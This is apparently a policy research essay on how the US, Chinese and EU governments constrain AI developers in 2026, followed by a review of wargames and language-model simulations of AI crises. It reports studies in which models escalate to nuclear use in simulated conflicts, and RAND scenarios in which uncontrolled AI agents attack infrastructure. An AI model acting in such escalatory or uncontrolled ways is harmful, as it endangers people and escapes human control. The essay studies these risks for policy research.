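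The bargaining explanation is the easiest of the three to confirm, because almost any mixed result looks like a compromise. It would be wrong if restrictions stayed in place after a company had offered all it could, or if the government kept making concessions for nothing in return.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems.

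Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which ruled differently partly because they applied different laws. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media, explains that one law focuses on malicious conduct by an adversary. In August a judge in California found the designation under that law unlawful. The other law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant. The dissenting judge argued that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

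This dispute is evidence against absorption. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put defence orders first, and a government determined to control Claude might have tried to use it. Instead, the Pentagon stopped buying, and Anthropic kept its two limits. The dispute doesn't fit capture well either, because Anthropic lost a large customer. The best explanation is a failed bargain in which the Pentagon could buy from other suppliers and Anthropic could sell to other customers. But the appeals ruling strengthens the Pentagon's position in future negotiations, because the Pentagon can now treat an openly stated restriction as a security risk. If other contractors quietly drop such limits, the government will have gained through contracts much of the control that absorption predicts.

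### The order on pre-release reviews

The best evidence for capture comes from May 2026. Early that month, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing testing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House was also preparing an executive order on reviews, and invited executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump.

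Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports that the review period was cut from a proposed 90 days to 30. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order specifies that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

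Regulatory capture predicts this timing, but the executives won less than the timing suggests. The May draft had also ruled out compulsory licensing, so they only shortened a review that any company could have declined. Trump gave a different reason for the delay, saying he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China. He may have believed this before anyone called him. Dated drafts and the messages between Trump and the executives would be much better evidence than the order of events.

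### The restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed that order, his government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

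Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about the reason for the export control order. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. RANE (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon warned of a weakness in Mythos 5, which made the White House worry about Chinese access.

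Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again about two weeks later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the controls.

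A company that gets its product back in exchange for promises fits the bargaining hypothesis well. However, Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards and was already monitoring for attempts to get round them, so the promises may have added little to what it was doing. Officials may have given way simply because a model with hundreds of millions of users was offline. The episode was also a hoop test for the absorption hypothesis, since a government that cannot stop a company from offering a model cannot control the model's development. Absorption passed, but this makes it only slightly more probable, because bargaining also requires a government that can carry out its threats.

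The administration later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Hostility towards Anthropic therefore cannot fully explain why officials interfered with releases, though it may explain why they treated Anthropic more harshly.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, which Trump called "morally binding" but nobody can enforce in court. Five days later, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the force's members, and reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief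 of staff, Susie Wiles.

Clayton's appointment as AI czar is ambiguous evidence. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI as a matter of national security, and Clayton has said it is one. But Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who has rejected a pause and thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang still advise the President.

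The force has 120 days to review the risks and existing laws, so its recommendations should be ready around the start of February 2027. They will be better evidence than the appointment for judging whether absorption, capture or bargaining is the best explanation. Absorption predicts that the force will recommend compulsory government access to unreleased models. Capture predicts voluntary rules and protection from stricter state laws, and bargaining predicts separate agreements with each company.

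### Weighing the cases

The table applies the arithmetic of process tracing to four of these events. Each percentage is a rough guess at how likely the event would be if that column's hypothesis were true. The last row multiplies the guesses in each column, assuming that the three hypotheses were equally likely at the start and that one of them is true.

| Event | Absorption | Capture | Bargaining |
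|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its limits and loses the Pentagon's business | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| The White House shortens reviews after executives object | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Commerce restores Fable 5 in return for promises | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Probability of the hypothesis | 1% | 16% | 83% |

Bargaining has the highest final probability, but its lead over capture depends largely on the Fable row. Someone who suspects that Amazon or another well-connected company used the government for its own ends might raise capture's figure in that row to 50%. The final probabilities would then be 51% for bargaining and 48% for capture.

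The low figure for absorption applies to 2026, when the government could choose among several companies with similar models. If one company moved far ahead, officials could no longer turn to its rivals and might decide they had to control it. A war with China could lead them to the same decision, as the history of radio suggests.

### Commerce and the intelligence agencies

Officials also bargained with one another. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, criticised analysts for explaining a government's actions as if one person had chosen them. It argued that decisions often result from bargaining among officials who run different organisations and want different things, so the outcome may be one that none of them would have chosen alone. To predict the outcome, we need to know who takes part, what each wants, and what power each has.

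In spring 2026 CAISI, a small civilian office, was the government's main tester of AI models. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the new testing agreements. The June order let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decide which models qualify for review. The order gives Commerce only a consulting role in designing the process and does not name it among the agencies the NSA director must consult about each decision.

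Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the order as a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted testing to give more weight to security. Officials including Cairncross then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. OpenAI and other companies defended CAISI, while Sacks warned that strict testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

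CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes an October plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, but a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the office. The office, since renamed CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent head and no new public reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article in La Nación.

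Rivalry between offices best explains why officials removed an announcement that the companies' competitors and foreign governments had already read, and why the civilian testers remained so poorly funded. A simpler explanation, that models such as Mythos became dangerous enough to need testers with security clearances, would account for the NSA's role and some of the secrecy, but not for the removal or the poor funding. However, most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, who may be describing the dispute in whatever way helps their own side.

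Allison's approach also explains how the same government could reject compulsory licensing on 2 June and force a model offline on 12 June. Commerce had lost influence over testing but still controlled export licences. It signed the letter, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the President, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick seems to have had less influence. An analyst who studied only the departments' legal powers would probably have predicted the wrong decision-makers.

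### China

The Chinese party-state has more ways to control companies from within. Many large companies have Communist Party committees, and the state sometimes buys a tiny stake that comes with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Regulators can also punish a company suddenly. In November 2020 they halted Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them.

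China therefore looks closer to absorption than the United States does, even where private investors own the companies. But Chinese regulators have also softened rules after receiving comments. Their draft rules of April 2023 would have made providers of generative AI responsible for the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars commented, regulators instead asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and the final rules exempted systems not offered to the public. Companies can influence the rules when the government also wants their technology to succeed.

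Outsiders can read Chinese regulations, fines, share registers and lists of approved models, but they cannot see what party committees discuss or which instructions officials give by telephone. In the United States, Anthropic's lawsuits put the Pentagon's reasons on the public record, but Chinese companies hardly ever sue the central government over such matters. A lack of public conflict is therefore about equally likely whether a company obeys every instruction or bargains successfully in private, so researchers can infer almost nothing from it about which is happening.

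### The European Union

The European Union relies on general legislation. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

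These powers resemble what Anthropic asked for in June, when it said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Companies have a right to be heard, can appeal to the EU's courts, and still have some room to bargain. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

Unlike the United States and China, the EU is not home to the leading AI developers. It can set conditions on their access to its large and wealthy market, but it cannot easily take over their research, and a company that dislikes an order can withhold its model from Europe. The Commission's first serious dispute with a leading developer will show whether it treats the AI Act as fixed rules or as a starting point for negotiation.

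### What the cases cannot settle

The American cases are not independent. The Pentagon dispute damaged relations with Anthropic, which may have contributed to the removal of CAISI's new director and the distrust behind the June order. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 30%, and two pieces of evidence are each four times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Together they raise its probability to 87% if they are independent, but only to 63% if the second follows from the first.

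Public cases also overrepresent conflict between the government and AI companies, because the NSA's tests are classified and companies have more reason to publicise an order they oppose than one they accept. A study based on these cases may therefore underestimate how much control the government already has.

President Trump's choices affected most of the American cases, so it is hard to tell how much they reflect American government in general and how much they reflect him. For example, he cancelled a signing ceremony overnight, which another president might not have done. Practices that have continued under both parties are a better guide to the future. One is voluntary testing by the Commerce Department, which began under President Biden and continued under Trump, despite Trump's criticism of Biden's AI policies. No other president has yet used export controls to pull an AI model from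 the market, so we do not know whether Trump's successors will treat the June order as a precedent.

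## Wargames and simulated actors

Researchers can use wargames to study decisions that case studies can't cover because no government has faced them yet, such as how to respond when a company claims to have built AGI. Players take roles in an invented conflict or crisis and make choices that affect what happens next, whereas in a written scenario the author makes every choice. Some researchers now give the roles to AI systems.

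### How a wargame works

Designers start with a question and choose the roles that matter to it. In a game about a race to AGI, one team might play the White House, another the Chinese leadership and a third an AI company. Each team gets a briefing on its aims, its powers and the situation. The briefings are usually incomplete and may differ, because leaders in a crisis rarely know everything their rivals know.

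In each turn, the teams discuss their options and make a move, such as tightening export controls or proposing talks. A referee then decides the outcome of these moves, a step known as adjudication. Some referees apply fixed rules or roll dice, while others rely on expert judgement. In a debriefing after the last turn, the players explain what they were trying to do and what they thought the others were doing. They may discover, for example, that one team meant an export ban as a warning and the other took it as preparation for war.

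Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played rival countries racing to AGI. Within an hour, the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The game is some evidence that American officials would consider a total ban, but not that a ban would make an invasion more likely, because the moderator supplied that link.

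Most games about AI are meant to generate ideas. A few groups play, the designers may adjust the scenario between sessions, and analysts look for problems and options they had missed. In an experimental game, many groups play the same scenario, but researchers change one condition for some of the groups and compare their decisions with those of the others. Only an experimental game can show that the condition changed what players did.

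### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises last two hours and require no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asks them what the President should do. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's, and changes halfway through. Girven, a team member, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of games.

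*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. In the scenario, American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players often recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would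 have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

This fits Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual capabilities. However, distrust of China may lead a player both to expect a first-mover advantage and to prefer an aggressive policy, so the exercises do not show that changing officials' minds about the advantage would change the policy they want.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, if China had attacked, but wanted China's help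 to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. The United States could hardly do both at once, so players looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also doubted that the government could shut down only the most dangerous systems.

This scenario looks more plausible after the Hugging Face breach than it did when RAND first ran it in spring 2025. In such a crisis, China could use the new US-China incident channel to tell Washington early on that Chinese systems were under attack. If American officials believed the message, it could stop them from preparing for the wrong crisis.

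*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, to launch cyberattacks. The government had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. It had also publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Public funding can therefore make a government more reluctant to restrain a developer, although players also saw the funding as a way to demand information. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared with open weights, so anyone could download and run it, and the government lost the leverage it had before.

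RAND's largest published set of exercises so far concerns an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that the 119 participants in ten exercises gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. One of the main questions they faced was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people trying to misuse them.

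Canada's government used a similar approach in spring 2025, when its Privy Council Office and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and offers them as a basis for more detailed planning.

### Intelligence Rising

The players in RAND's exercises all advise the same government, so no opposing team responds to their decisions. In Intelligence Rising, an earlier game, teams play rival governments and technology companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. In those games, races to develop AI repeatedly destabilised the simulated world, and countries needed to cooperate to avoid catastrophe. Corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. Governments tended to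 make policy slowly and in reaction to events, and elections disrupted policymaking.

Forty-three is a large number of games, but the facilitators who noticed these patterns also ran the games. If they already believed races were dangerous, their decisions during play could have made races turn out badly. Independent observers could provide better evidence by recording each team's choices separately from the consequences.

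### How far to trust the results

Most players have never held the job they are playing. The table shows who took part in the four Robot Insurgency exercises, with "principals" meaning the most senior officials.

| Players | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
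| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom were in the last exercise. Even the principals were not risking their careers or a war. Nobody played the President, who makes the final decision and can change his mind overnight, as the cancelled signing ceremony in May 2026 shows.

The designers also influence the results. In RAND's exercises, they write both turns in advance, so players cannot prevent the second crisis by handling the first one well. They also supply courses of action for the players to discuss, which may steer players towards some options. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action after the early runs. These changes helped sharpen the discussion but make it harder to compare the groups.

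A few games cannot show how often something would happen. Suppose none of the six groups in a set of exercises recommends attacking Chinese data centres. At the 95% confidence level, the true share of similar groups that would recommend it could still be as high as 39%. If none did in 43 games, the limit would fall to about 7%, but that figure would apply only to groups playing this game. The chance that a real government would attack might be much higher or lower.

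The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider defend games as a research method in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022). They point out that researchers can rarely observe the decisions that interest them most, because nuclear crises are uncommon and governments keep the records secret. A game puts a group under pressure and makes its members argue with one another, which resembles how governments decide more closely than a survey does. They advise researchers to recruit players suited to the question, plan for bias in the design and consider how far the results apply.

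Pauly studied records of wargames that American officials and experts played during the Cold War, and found that players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Lin-Greenberg ran experimental games with military officers, who responded less aggressively when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Schneider and two colleagues ran a game with 580 players to test how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. Teams that feared their own nuclear systems were vulnerable did not rush to strike first, but having a way to disable the enemy's systems gave teams a confidence that encouraged more aggressive attacks.

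Schneider's result is useful for predicting what governments would do shortly before AGI. Her game suggests that the leading state's overconfidence deserves as much attention as the trailing state's fear, which is the focus of theories of preventive attack. The game concerned cyber weapons, so researchers would need to test directly whether the same is true of AGI.

Researchers could turn Two Moonshots into an experiment. They could tell half the groups that inspectors can reliably measure China's progress and the other half that they can't, then count how many groups in each half recommend talks. If reliable inspection raised the share from 50% to 90%, about 20 groups in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it raised the share only to 70%, researchers would need about 93 groups in each half for the same chance, or more than 2,000 players at 12 to a group. RAND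 has already run hundreds of games, so the smaller experiment is feasible if every group plays the same scenario.

### Language models as leaders

Language models can play hundreds of wargames overnight, which would solve the shortage of games if the models behaved like leaders. Early tests suggested that they did not. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated conflicts, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to models simulating such teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also made much the same choices whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so the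 simulations could not show how a change of leader would affect a crisis.

In a more elaborate test, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

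At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, according to *New Scientist*. Full-scale strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but never withdrew or accommodated their opponent.

The models' results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Every game produced a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, so the models may have treated the crisis as a contest they had to win. Real leaders can end a crisis with concessions on both sides, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba.

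*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model advised. Eight models, including newer versions of Claude and Gemini, answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

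The figures of 1.9% and 95% are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, with two decisions in each, or about 31 decisions a game. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45,

or 45%. Differences between the models, the accidents and the pressure that built up over many turns may account for the rest. A headline about how often AI "goes nuclear" therefore means little unless it specifies whether it is counting answers or whole games.

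The models' answers were also unstable. Only the order of the options changed between runs, but all five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt mentioned a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the answers and varying the countries before attributing a tendency to a model.

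These studies are more useful as tests of AI advisers than as predictions of what leaders would do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models could still affect the advice those humans receive. Officials deciding whether to rely on such advice should know that it may change when someone asks the same question again. A model that uses nuclear weapons in nearly every game is also a poor substitute for leaders, because the players in Pauly's records were reluctant to use them. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in either study and may behave differently, so researchers would have to test them alongside human players in the same game.

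### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers have had more success with models that imitate ordinary people. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents, and its answers resembled those of the groups it was imitating. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model predicted their answers to a major social survey 85% as accurately as they repeated their own answers two weeks later. Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects but tended to be too large.

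James Bisbee and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that ChatGPT's average answers were close to those of real Americans but varied too little, and that the relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later. Jensen and colleagues cite further research in which models' survey answers became nearly random when researchers shuffled the answer options. Many of these tests used old models, so the size of the errors has probably changed.

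Public opinion on AI changes faster than a model's training data. A model trained only on data from 2023, when Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, would probably have been wrong about which party was more worried in 2026. Simulated respondents are therefore a poor guide to how voters would react to AGI, but they can help researchers find confusing questions before paying for a real survey.

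### Questions that suit a game

Wargames are best at finding misunderstandings and missing plans, because a single example can be enough. If a group of experienced officials discovers that it cannot shut down infected robots without shutting down everything else, the government has a problem to solve, even if the group was not typical. The exercise cannot show how likely a robot attack is. For that, the government would do better to ask forecasters, and to keep the game's vivid story from influencing their estimates.

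The US-China incident channel would be a good subject for a game. Former officials from both countries could play their own governments, with each side receiving different evidence about an escaped AI agent. They would have to decide whether to notify the other side, what to reveal and whether to believe the reply. The debriefing could compare what each sender meant with what the other side understood. If the Chinese players read an American warning as an accusation, the two governments could change the wording before a real incident.

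Language models could help prepare such a game by playing it thousands of times and listing unusual moves, including ways to exploit the channel. Former officials could then judge which moves a government might really attempt and how to respond to them. How often the models chose a move would not matter, since a rare one could be the most dangerous.
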